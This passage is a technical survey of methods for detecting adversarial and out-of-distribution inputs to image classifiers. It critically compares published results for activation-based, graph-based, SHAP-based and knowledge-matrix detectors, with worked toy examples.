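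These results help explain why the nearest-neighbour detectors scored poorly. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors was close to chance against PGD and AutoAttack on this same CIFAR-10 network. The rebuilding test scores 0.97 and 1.00, although it also uses only the activations from a single pass and learns only from clean images. The activations therefore contained evidence of these attacks that the neighbour labels did not capture.

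A few large shifts may matter less than the method's name suggests. When Yun and colleagues removed the concentration factor from the rebuilding score, its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.96 to 0.95. Removing the error-size factor lowered it to 0.86. The detector did worse on ViT-B/16, a transformer, with AUROCs against PGD of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100.

Results at a fixed threshold are less impressive than the AUROCs. At an FPR of 5% on CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught 99% of PGD images, 90% of Carlini-Wagner images, 89% of AutoAttack images and 85% of FGSM images. In a further test against FGSM, it caught only 58% at an FPR of 1%. The AutoAttack result is puzzling. The detector missed 6% of those images even at an FPR of 50%, and the published rates imply an AUROC of at most 0.96. They therefore can't come from the same test as the AUROC of 1.00 above, although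 the stated size limit is the same.

### Calibrating on clean images

The detector needs three separate sets of clean images and no adversarial ones. In the main calibration test, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 images to train the rebuilding networks and transformations, 5,000 to rank the scores, and another 5,000 to set the threshold. With 999 calibration images, for example, the threshold for a 5% FPR is the 950th lowest score. If future clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, this rule keeps the FPR at or below 5% on average. In the test, the FPR on 5,000 further images was 5.6%, within the expected random variation.

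The guarantee doesn't hold if the images change. With the original threshold, the FPR was 6.5% on blurred images, 35% on images with random noise and 79% on pixelated images. Setting a new threshold for each type of change, using examples of it, brought the FPR back to about 5%. That helps an operator who knows that a new camera produces noisy images, but not one who receives an unpredictable mixture. A higher threshold also lets more attacks through.

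### Turning a forward pass into a graph

The detector described in *NeuroTrace* receives a record of the whole computation and learns for itself which relations between layers matter. It builds and uses this record as follows:

1. Run the input through the classifier and turn its activations into nodes. In a fully connected layer, each neuron becomes a node. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, each filter's output becomes a node.
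2. Describe each node by the mean, overall size and share of zeros of its activations, and drop nodes whose activations fall below a threshold.
3. Connect two nodes if one feeds into the other, and label the connection with the classifier's weight.
4. Train a graph neural network to separate the graphs of clean inputs from those of adversarial ones.

The graph neural network updates each node three times using the average of its neighbours' values, so a node's final values reflect activity up to three connections away. The network then averages the values of all nodes and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial.

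In the toy classifier, the penultimate layer would contribute two nodes for the first cat image, whose activations are (3, 1, 0, 0), and four for the second. In the experiments, an image given to the ResNet-20 classifier produces about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 connections.

On CIFAR-10, *NeuroTrace* reports AUROCs above 0.99 for all six attacks when the detector was trained and tested on the same attack. At an FPR of 1%, the detector caught 89% to 91% of the images from white-box attacks and 97% to 99% of those from black-box attacks. The test used 200 clean images per attack, so an FPR of 1% is only two false alarms.

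Transfer to unseen attacks also looked excellent. A detector trained only on white-box attacks had AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 on black-box attacks, and one trained only on black-box attacks had AUROCs of 0.999 to 1.000 on white-box attacks. But the published percentages suggest very small test sets. In one row, a recall of 100%, a precision of 96.77% and an accuracy of 98.33% are consistent with 30 adversarial images, all detected, and one false alarm among 30 clean images. Tests of that size are too small to establish how the detector performs at an FPR of 1%.

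The attacks were also unusually strong. They could change each colour value by up to 0.3, about ten times the limit that Croce and Hein used. Changes this large can be plainly visible, so detecting them may not require a detailed record of the computation.

*NeuroTrace* also tests the detector on two malware classifiers, one trained on the EMBER dataset and the other on recordings of program behaviour. The detector separated clean and adversarial inputs perfectly for both. Each test used a single attack, which altered the classifier's input features, and the detector had trained on that attack. These results show that the method works on classifiers other than image networks, but not how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack on them.

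It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributes. The classifier's weights are the same for every input, so only the activation summaries and the set of remaining nodes can distinguish an adversarial input from a clean one. A simpler detector might do as well with the same summaries, but *NeuroTrace* lists that comparison as future work. It compares its detector only with CIGA, another graph method. CIGA detected 90% of PGD images and the new detector 99.75%, but the new detector had trained on PGD images, whereas CIGA learns only from clean inputs.

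Building a graph took a measured 16 to 21 seconds per image, although another part of the paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds. Each graph takes up 5.3 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes for the image's pixel values. Because of the time and storage required, the method suits investigations after an incident better than live screening.

### One score for mistakes, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

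Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, follow the classifier's developing answer with a method called MACS. It needs no examples of bad inputs and uses the same score for ordinary mistakes, corrupted images, OOD inputs and attacks. It has four steps:

1. At each chosen layer, compress the activations, keeping the directions that most affect the layer's output.
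2. Group the compressed activations of the training images into clusters, and record what share of each cluster belongs to each class.
3. For a new input, use its clusters to estimate the class probabilities at each layer. Together, these estimates form a map with one row per class and one column per layer.
4. Compare this map with the average map of training images that the classifier correctly and confidently assigned to the predicted class.

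The score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern. Suppose the typical bear image has bear probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 in three layers, with the rest going to ape. A clean bear image with 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.99. An adversarial ape photo with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 also has a high bear probability in the last layer, but it scores only 0.82 because its ape probability in the middle layer is 0.8.

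Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on CIFAR-100 with a VGG16 and a ViT-B/16 classifier. One competitor was feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's output for an image with its outputs for filtered copies. Each cell gives the AUROC for VGG16, then for ViT-B/16:

| Bad inputs | MACS | Softmax confidence | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but misclassified | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
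| OOD, house numbers | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.94 |
| OOD, scenes | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.86 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| BIM | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.83 |
| PGD | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.91 / 0.81 |

MACS is rarely the best method on VGG16, but it never fails completely. Softmax confidence is better than MACS at finding ordinary mistakes, but it does little better than chance against PGD and BIM, which produce confident errors. It does detect Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, because they stop just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low. A Mahalanobis detector did much worse than MACS when its training examples were unsuitable. On ViT-B/16, the detector's AUROC for scenes was 0.99 after training on scenes and 0.03 after training on house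 numbers.

Even with these AUROCs, the detectors miss many bad inputs. Capelli and colleagues set one threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified clean images, since an operator can't know what kind of error to expect. Averaged over corrupted, OOD and attacked images, MACS missed 60% with VGG16 and 53% with ViT-B/16. Feature squeezing missed 60% and 57%, and softmax confidence 63% and 60%. MACS's clearest advantage over feature squeezing is speed. It takes about three times as long as the VGG16 classifier and about as long as ViT-B/16, while feature squeezing takes roughly 290 and 180 times as long.

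### Keeping a detector when the classifier changes

All these detectors depend on the network they were built for. Suppose a detector for the toy classifier has learned that high activations in the third and fourth neurons indicate an error. If the owner trains a new classifier, the neurons in those positions may respond to fur or whiskers, and the old rule would then flag ordinary cats. A different architecture may not have the same number of neurons.

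Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, tried to keep most of the detector and adapt only its inputs. The original detector takes activations from four depths of the old network and converts each set into a vector of 128 numbers. It links vectors that point in similar directions and passes the resulting graph to a graph neural network. After a change of classifier, the method works as follows:

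1. Freeze the graph neural network, including its final output stage.
2. Learn new conversions that turn the new classifier's activations into four vectors of 128 numbers.
3. Run each image through the old classifier too, and use its vectors to correct those of the new one.
4. Pass the corrected vectors to the frozen graph neural network.

If v is a vector from the new classifier and u is the corresponding one from the old classifier, the corrected vector is

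ṽ = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u))

R is a small network trained on clean and adversarial images. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction changes each entry of v by at most 0.1. If an entry is 0.80 and R outputs 2 for it, the corrected entry is 0.80 + 0.1 × tanh(2) ≈ 0.896.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared this method with training a new detector from scratch. They used three datasets, three changes of network, five amounts of training data and four attacks, and repeated everything three times. All four attacks were detector-aware. GraphRectify had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for training from scratch. In this table, each cell gives GraphRectify first and training from scratch second:

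| Share of training data | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.826 / 0.867 | 0.564 / 0.727 | 0.903 / 0.771 |
| 5% | 0.933 / 0.910 | 0.758 / 0.802 | 0.944 / 0.838 |
| 10% | 0.943 / 0.916 | 0.819 / 0.821 | 0.947 / 0.830 |
| 25% | 0.942 / 0.905 | 0.869 / 0.824 | 0.943 / 0.834 |
| 100% | 0.932 / 0.888 | 0.870 / 0.840 | 0.954 / 0.821 |

With 1% of the data, training from scratch worked better than reuse on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, although reuse might be expected to help most when data are scarce. On STL-10, a photograph collection with few labelled images, training from scratch was also better with 5% of the data, and the two were about the same with 10%. On SVHN, GraphRectify was better at every data size.

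The next table breaks the averages down by attack and by change of network. "Direct reuse" means applying the old detector without any adaptation:

| Condition | GraphRectify | From scratch | Direct reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.264 |
| PGD | 0.874 | 0.810 | 0.287 |
| AutoPGD-style attack | 0.912 | 0.877 | 0.319 |
| Carlini-Wagner-style attack | 0.885 | 0.835 | 0.326 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 0.879 | 0.855 | 0.444 |
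| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.311 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.850 | 0.781 | 0.141 |

Direct reuse does far worse than chance. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the networks, but the attacks probably contribute too, because they lower the detector's scores for adversarial images, possibly below those of clean images. Direct reuse also had little chance of working with MobileNetV2, because the conversions into 128 numbers were random wherever its layer sizes didn't match the old network's.

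The comparison with training from scratch is also somewhat uneven. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the original detector trained for ten rounds, but the detector trained from scratch had only five, the same number GraphRectify needed to adapt. Each round used at most 2,560 images, so even with "100%" of the CIFAR-10 data, the detector trained from scratch used less than a third of the 42,000 training images. Longer training might close some of the gap. On SVHN, where both detectors trained for 30 rounds, GraphRectify's lead was the largest.

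Further tests make it doubtful that the benefit comes from the reused graph neural network. The average AUROC was 0.819, lower than training from scratch, both without the correction step and when that step received zeros in place of the old classifier's vectors. The whole gain therefore depends on running the old classifier on every image. The old classifier may simply provide extra evidence, since an image altered to fool the new classifier may not affect the old one in the same way. A detector trained from scratch on both networks' activations would be a fairer comparison.

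The old classifier may also have made the attacks less effective. GraphRectify blocks gradients at the old classifier's vectors, even after training. If the attacks left this block in place, they couldn't calculate how a change to the image would affect the correction through the old network. An attacker who removed the block might do better. Even if the gain survives such an attack, the owner has to keep running the old classifier, which the new one was meant to replace.

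## SHAP values of penultimate-layer neurons

An activation measures how strongly a neuron responds to an input, but even a strong response hardly affects the classifier's answer if the final layer gives that neuron little weight. An attribution measures the neuron's effect on the answer. If attacks work by giving influence to the wrong neurons, attributions might reveal the attacks more clearly than activations do. The best-known detector built on this idea uses SHAP values, which divide credit among the neurons by a rule from game theory.

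### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, are a way to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. Each player's share is the amount they add to the payoff when they join, averaged over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time. When the method is used to explain a classifier, the players are neurons or input features and the payoff is one of the classifier's outputs.

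In an example with two neurons, the output is 1 if neither neuron's value is known, 3 if only the first is known, 2 if only the second is known, and 8 if both are known. Learning the first neuron's value first adds 2, and then learning the second's adds 5. In the other order, the second adds 1 and the first adds 6. Each neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 4 for the first neuron and 3 for the second. These sum to 7, the total increase in the output from 1 to 8.

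For n neurons, the value of neuron j is

φⱼ = Σ over S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of neurons that don't include j, and v(S) is the payoff for S. The factor in front is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the neurons in S join before j.

A classifier can't run with some of its neurons missing, so v(S) needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined it as the output to expect when only the values of the neurons in S are known, and named the resulting attributions SHAP values. They proved that no other additive attribution has all three of these properties:

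- The attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average one.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets no credit.
- If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever the other features do, its credit doesn't fall.

The expected output has two common definitions. The marginal version fills in the unknown neurons with values from the training data, regardless of the known ones, while the conditional version uses only values that fit the known ones. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, with a mean of 1, and the output is the first activation. When both activations are 3, the marginal SHAP values are 2 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. The conditional values are both 1, because knowing either activation reveals the other. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several methods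 that estimate marginal values for deep networks but none that estimates conditional ones, so the calculations below use the marginal version.

Calculating SHAP values exactly is usually impossible because it involves every possible set of neurons, and 64 neurons form about 18 billion billion sets. Deep SHAP, an approximation by Lundberg and Lee, calculates attributions for a network's simple components and passes them backwards from the output. It treats nonlinear components as linear, so its results are generally inexact. However, an exact formula exists for the last step, from penultimate activations to logits.

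### The formula for a linear final layer

The logit of class c is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant:

z_c = b_c + Σⱼ w_cj hⱼ

Let mⱼ be the mean activation of neuron j in the training data. If only the neurons in S have known values, the expected logit is

v(S) = b_c + Σ over j in S of w_cj hⱼ + Σ over j not in S of w_cj mⱼ

Adding neuron j to the set replaces w_cj mⱼ with w_cj hⱼ and leaves everything else unchanged. The neuron therefore adds the same amount no matter which others joined before it, and the average over all orders is that amount:

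φ_cj = w_cj (hⱼ − mⱼ)

Suppose three neurons have activations h = (2, 0.5, 1), their means are (1, 1, 1), and the weights for the class "cat" are (0.5, −1, 2). The contributions are

- 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5
- −1 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.5
- 2 × (1 − 1) = 0

With b = 0, the cat logit is 2.5 for this input and 1.5 for the mean activations, and the contributions add up to the difference of 1, as they should. The second neuron raises the cat logit because its weight is negative and its activation is below average. The third has the largest weight but contributes zero because its activation is exactly average.

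(Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for the contributions but state that the starting value is b. It should be b plus the weighted sum of the means, or 1.5 in this example.)

### A detector trained on SHAP signatures

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, expected attacked images to produce unusual explanations. They built their detector in four steps:

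1. Attack images with many methods and settings, each time aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class. Keep the altered image only if the classifier assigns it to that class.
2. For each clean or adversarial image, calculate the SHAP value of every penultimate neuron for every class. Fidel and colleagues used DeepExplainer, a software tool that implements a version of Deep SHAP.
3. Join these values into one long vector, the SHAP signature.
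4. Train a second network to separate the signatures of clean images from those of adversarial ones.

The second network has three hidden layers with 256, 128 and 16 neurons, and a single output between 0 and 1. Training ran for at most 500 passes through the data and stopped early if the error on held-out images hadn't improved for 20 passes. The main figures are:

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
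| Classifier | ResNet-56 | Small convolutional network |
| Classifier's accuracy | 93.39% | 99.25% |
| Length of signature | 64 neurons × 10 classes = 640 | 128 neurons × 10 classes = 1,280 |
| Training images, clean / adversarial | 19,463 / 10,134 | 27,239 / 26,500 |
| Test images, clean / adversarial | 9,339 / 7,995 | 9,910 / 9,679 |
| AUROC, attacks seen in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| AUROC, unseen attacks | 0.965 | 0.973 |

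Most strikingly, the SHAP detectors transferred better to unseen attacks than detectors trained on raw activations, which often transferred badly. More varied training data alone could explain this difference. Fidel and colleagues trained on every attack except the one they tested, while Metzen and colleagues trained each of their detectors on a single attack.

The unseen attacks were also not entirely new to the detector. Fidel and colleagues counted each combination of attack method and distance measure as a separate attack. When they held out PGD with the L2 distance, for example, the detector could still train on other versions of PGD or on BIM, which works in nearly the same way. They tested a separate detector for each unseen attack, on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Because this changed the mix of test images, the higher score for unseen attacks on MNIST doesn't mean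 that leaving out an attack helps.

Fidel and colleagues probably also left misclassified clean images out of their test. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and they used 9,339 clean ones, exactly the number that a classifier with 93.39% accuracy gets right. Misclassified clean images caused a large share of the false alarms in Katzir and Elovici's experiment. Leaving them out is reasonable if the detector's only task is to find attacks, but an operator can't remove them from live traffic in advance.

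### The altered car

Fidel and colleagues drew each CIFAR-10 signature as a grid with 64 rows, one per neuron, and ten columns, one per class. A cell is red if the neuron supported the class and blue if it counted against it. The three ordinary cars in their illustration share five distinctive rows with bright red cells in the "automobile" and "truck" columns. The three ordinary cats share a patch of red cells in the upper middle of the grid.

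They then used PGD to alter a photo of a car until the classifier labelled it "cat". The two versions look the same to a person. The altered car's signature keeps two of the five car rows, loses the other three, and gains part of the cats' red patch. None of the ordinary cars or cats in the illustration shows this mixture.

Their interpretation draws on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas and colleagues distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. Both help to predict the class, but a small change to the input can overturn only the non-robust ones. Wheels and windows are robust features of a car. A non-robust feature might be a faint texture that people don't notice but that happens to be common in photos of cars. On this reading:

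- the two surviving rows are robust car features, which the attack couldn't remove;
- the three lost rows are non-robust car features;
- the part of the red patch that appeared is made up of non-robust cat features;
- the missing part of the patch is made up of robust cat features, which the attack couldn't add.

Fidel and colleagues call this "merely a speculation", and one picture can't establish it. Some car neurons may have survived for a simpler reason. An attack succeeds as soon as the cat score is higher than the car score, which doesn't require suppressing every car neuron. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could attack the surviving neurons directly. If small changes to the image could suppress them, they wouldn't be robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

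A second illustration supports the more modest claim that adversarial signatures are unusual. Fidel and colleagues plotted the signatures using UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. The clean test images formed ten clusters, one for each class, and many of the adversarial images formed a separate cluster. The signatures therefore help distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, but the plot does not show that they reflect robust features, because any consistent difference between clean and attacked images would produce a similar picture.

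### What the signature adds to the activations

If the signature explains logits, the formula for a linear layer applies, and the signature contains no information that the activations lack. The toy classifier from the first section makes this easy to see. Suppose the mean activation of each of its four neurons is 1. The signatures of the two cat images, with activations (3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 9, 9), are then:

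| Neuron | First image: cat, dog, ship | Second image: cat, dog, ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −1, 2, −3 | 8, −16, 24 |
| 4 | 1, −2, 3 | −8, 16, −24 |

The signatures differ clearly even though the logits are identical, so a detector could tell the images apart. But the activations differ just as clearly. Each row is a neuron's fixed weights multiplied by its activation's deviation from the mean. In the third row, the weights 1, −2 and 3 are multiplied by −1 for the first image and by 8 for the second. Only four of the twelve entries in each signature can therefore vary independently.

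In the same way, the 640 entries for a CIFAR-10 image depend on just 64 activations. As long as a neuron has a nonzero weight for at least one class, anyone who knows the weights and means can recover its activation from the signature:

hⱼ = mⱼ + φ_cj / w_cj

The detector's first layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. Any weighted sum of signature entries is also a weighted sum of activations plus a constant:

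Σ over c and j of a_cj φ_cj = Σⱼ (Σ over c of a_cj w_cj) hⱼ + constant

A detector with the same architecture could therefore produce exactly the same outputs from the 64 activations, and its first layer would need 16,384 weights instead of 163,840. The car's mixed signature would also be visible in the activations, where some neurons typical of cars would stay active while some typical of cats became active.

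The signature can still make a practical difference, because it changes the scale of the data. The squared distance between two signatures is

Σⱼ (Σ over c of w_cj²) (hⱼ − h′ⱼ)²

so each neuron counts in proportion to the sum of its squared weights. In the toy classifier, these sums are 5, 3, 14 and 14. A given difference in the third neuron's activation therefore counts almost five times as much as the same difference in the second's. A detector that compares distances would pay more attention to neurons that strongly affect the logits. A trained network might also learn faster from inputs on this scale, or it might generalize worse. The formula can't settle that.

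The argument changes somewhat if the signature explains probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear and a neuron's credit then depends on the other neurons too. The first toy image already has a 93.6% probability of being a cat, so further evidence for "cat" can raise the probability by only 6.4 percentage points, however much it raises the logit. The resulting signature is a nonlinear function of the activations, and providing it might help a detector that would otherwise have to learn that function. But the signature still contains no new information about the input, since only the activations vary between images.

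Fidel and colleagues don't state which of the two they explained. In their notation, the softmax output is the classifier's final layer, which suggests they explained probabilities but isn't conclusive.

They also didn't train the same detector on raw activations. They list the published results of earlier activation-based detectors, but those results come from different classifiers, attacks and test images. Gorbett and Blanchard's linear detectors did very well on CIFAR-10 without SHAP, although each was trained on the attack it was tested on. A fair comparison needs only two detectors, one trained on SHAP signatures and the other on activations scaled to equal variance, with the same images and the same held-out attacks. Without it, the AUROC of 0.966 is evidence that these attacks can be detected from the penultimate layer, but not that SHAP helps to detect them.

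The formula also matters for security because it makes the SHAP values of logits differentiable. The contribution of neuron j changes by w_cj for each unit of change in its activation, so an attacker who knows the classifier and the detector can calculate gradients through both. Fidel and colleagues left such detector-aware attacks to future work and remarked that they are "not trivial" because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable, but this obstacle doesn't exist for logits.

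### SHAP values from several layers

SHAP values may add more information in earlier layers. Several nonlinear steps separate an early neuron from the logits, so its SHAP value is no longer a fixed multiple of its activation. The same activation may matter a lot for one image and not at all for another, depending on which later neurons are active.

In *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, Lin and Yu (2023) calculated SHAP values layer by layer and used them to detect adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose as they added layers. They also tried a much simpler input, a bitmap that marks which neurons are critical to the decision but not how much each contributes. In a toy example with four neurons, a neuron counts as critical for "cat" if its contribution is at least 1. An image with contributions of 4, 0, −1 and 1 then has the bitmap 1, 0, 0, 1, and an image with contributions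 of 4, 0, 8 and −8 has the bitmap 1, 0, 1, 0.

The bitmap was more accurate than SHAP values from one layer or a few layers, and about as accurate as SHAP values from all layers. It also greatly reduced the computation needed to train and run the detector. If this result holds more widely, knowing which neurons drive a decision may be more useful than knowing the exact size of their contributions. In the penultimate layer, though, such a bitmap is only another way to record activations. When the weight is positive, a logit contribution exceeds the limit t exactly when the activation exceeds mⱼ + t/w_cj, so fixed thresholds on the activations would produce the same bitmap.

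The improvement from adding layers could also come from either the SHAP values or the wider coverage of the network. Attacks show up at different depths, so a detector given more layers should do better whether it receives SHAP values or activations. Isolating the effect of SHAP would require comparing the two on the same set of layers.

A longer version of the work, Lin's (2023) master's thesis, also titled *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, comes closer to such a test. Lin used three datasets and combined the critical neurons of many images into a "decision graph", which helps to choose the best single layer for a SHAP signature. The graph also supports an "activation status" detector, which uses SHAP to choose the neurons but then receives only their activations, so it doesn't need a new SHAP calculation for every input. Lin describes both detectors as lightweight but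 effective, and reports that detection also worked for attacks absent from training.

This suggests a more modest role for SHAP, as a way to decide which activations to monitor. However, because the second detector uses neurons selected with SHAP, comparing the two detectors can't show how well activations would work without it. Testing this would require a third detector that uses all the activations of the same layer.

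### Are hidden activations enough?

The penultimate SHAP values for logits can be recovered from the activations, which is a reason to favour using activations. Other researchers argue that activations are the wrong starting point. In *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough*, Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta (2024) proposed replacing them with a "knowledge matrix", which describes how the whole network turns one input into logits. Armenta (2026) developed the theory further in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* and tested the matrix against activations.

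The first of the argument's two objections to activations is that they depend on arbitrary choices of scale. For example, a ReLU neuron might have an activation of 2, a mean activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. If you double its incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weight, its activation becomes 4 and its mean 2, but the network's output stays the same for every input. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different activations.

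SHAP values have an advantage here because this rescaling doesn't change them. The neuron's contribution is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 before the change and 0.25 × (4 − 2) = 0.5 after it. But dividing each activation by its standard deviation gives the same protection, and the Mahalanobis distance also cancels out such changes of scale. None of these methods helps if the neurons change places, because a detector trained with a particular neuron in position 3 would then receive a different neuron's value there.

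The second complaint is that activations don't determine how a network behaves near an input. Suppose an image produces the penultimate activations (2, 1). If you add 1 to the first cat weight and subtract 2 from the second, the cat logit changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The activations and logits for this image stay the same, but a slightly different image with activations (2.1, 1) now has a cat logit 0.1 higher than before.

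The knowledge matrix records this local behaviour. Near almost any input x, a ReLU network acts as a linear function plus a constant:

z = Jx + c

Here J contains the gradient of each logit with respect to each input value. The knowledge matrix is

M(x) = [ J diag(x) | c ]

The matrix has one row per class, one column per input value, and a final column for the combined effect of the network's constants. Each entry outside the final column is a gradient multiplied by an input value, and each row sums to the logit of its class.

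Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 3x₂)
- cat logit = 2h₁ + h₂
- dog logit = −h₁ + 4h₂ + 3

For x = (2, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0. Near this input, the second neuron stays inactive, so the cat logit is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 and the dog logit is −x₁ − x₂ + 4. The rows of the matrix are (4, 2, −2) for cat and (−2, −1, 4) for dog. The entries in each row add up to the correct logit, 4 for cat and 1 for dog.

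Armenta proves that two ReLU networks that compute the same function near an input have the same matrix there, even if their architectures differ. This holds except at inputs on a boundary between two linear pieces. If no input value is zero, the matrix also determines the local function. Armenta points out that ordinary gradient-based attributions share these properties if they include a column for the constants, so the matrix is best seen as a particular arrangement of known attributions.

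Neither complaint matters much to a detector built for one fixed classifier, since nobody rescales its neurons or changes its weights between inputs. The matrix improves such a detector only if it separates clean from adversarial inputs better than activations do, and Leblanc and colleagues suggested that it might. They fitted an ellipsoid around the matrices of each class, flagged inputs far from the training data, and reported promising results for simple networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They also proved that the distance between two matrices is at least as large as the distance between the corresponding logits, so an attack that changes the logits must also change the matrix. This theorem doesn't make attacks detectable, because replacing a photo of a cat with an ordinary photo of a dog changes the matrix too.

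Armenta then ran the comparison with activations, using an AlexNet classifier on CIFAR-10 and 16 attacks. Six standard detectors learned from clean images only, and each received three kinds of input: the penultimate activations, the activations of all hidden layers joined together, or the knowledge matrix. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Knowledge matrix | Penultimate activations | All hidden layers |
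|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.638 | 0.917 | 0.208 |
| Kernel density | 0.788 | 0.909 | 0.289 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.798 | 0.904 | 0.165 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.518 | 0.853 | 0.175 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.374 | 0.847 | 0.176 |
| One-class SVM | 0.550 | 0.512 | 0.356 |

The penultimate activations did best with five of the six detectors. The exception, the one-class SVM, was close to chance with both the activations and the matrix. When Armenta chose the best detector separately for each attack, the activations did best on all 16 attacks, averaging 0.918 compared with 0.798 for the matrix. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues reached 0.937, though it had the advantage of training on each attack.

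The matrix's size may be part of the problem. It has 30,730 entries for a CIFAR-10 image at its original size, and normal variation becomes harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows. Armenta therefore compressed both inputs before giving them to the Mahalanobis detector. With 16 dimensions each, the activations scored 0.925 and the matrix 0.817. The matrix's score fell to 0.590 as the number of dimensions rose to 512. Compression clearly helped, but the activations scored higher than the matrix at every size.

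The AUROC of 0.165 for all hidden layers is strange because it means that the detector usually rated adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. Reversing its score would have given 0.835. Other detectors have improved by using several layers, but they generally scored each layer separately and then combined the scores. Joining the activations instead may give the largest layers too much influence.

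Armenta no longer claims that the knowledge matrix is better for detecting attacks, and argues that nothing in the theory implied it would be. A complete description of a network's local behaviour can include much variation unrelated to attacks. The evidence comes from one network and one dataset, and the matrix assigns credit to pixels rather than neurons, so the result doesn't directly show whether SHAP values of penultimate neurons help. It does show that an attribution can contain more information about a network's computation than the penultimate activations do and still be a worse input for a detector. SHAP values of input features, which *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) used to detect attacks on ImageNet photographs, should therefore also be compared with activations.

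## Explanations in terms of input features and training examples

An attribution can also divide the credit for a prediction among the pixels, words or other features of the input. If an attack causes a classifier to label a photo "bear" when it still looks like an ape, the pixels that count as evidence for a bear may form an unusual pattern that a detector can look for.

In an early test, *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2019) calculated pixel-level SHAP values for 10,000 ImageNet photographs and their attacked copies. Using these values, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) distinguished the originals from the attacked copies with at least 99.8% accuracy. But all the attacks were versions of BIM, and the detector had trained on the same versions, so the result gives little evidence of how well it would detect other attacks.

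### How unevenly the pixels matter

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, used a simpler attribution called leave-one-out. It sets one pixel value to zero and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls:

φᵢ = p(x) − p(x with value i set to 0)

For most clean images, a single input value has little effect on the classifier's output, so the attributions are all close to zero. Attacked images have more spread-out attributions. Yang and colleagues measured the spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose these percentiles are −0.001 and 0.002 for a clean ape photo and −0.04 and 0.05 for the attacked version. The ranges are 0.003 and 0.09, and a threshold between them separates the two images.

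The likely reason is that attacks such as Carlini-Wagner stop just past the boundary between two classes, where small changes to the image have a large effect on the probabilities. Attacks that push further into the wrong class should therefore escape detection, and Yang and colleagues found that they do. Distance from the boundary may also explain why Saito and Wang found the opposite pattern, with smaller attributions for attacked images than for clean ones. In their example, the classifier labelled an altered photo of an elephant "ping-pong ball" with 99.2% confidence, so the image was probably far from a boundary.

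To catch confident errors as well, ML-LOO applies the same calculation to neurons in the hidden layers, replacing p with the neuron's activation. A logistic regression combines the neurons' interquartile ranges into one score. This needs no extra runs of the classifier, because each run already computes the hidden-layer activations.

For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on 1,000 attacked images paired with their originals and tested them on another 1,000 pairs. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10. The JSMA attack changes only a few pixels, and the Boundary attack needs only the classifier's final label.

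| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO | ML-LOO, trained on Carlini-Wagner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
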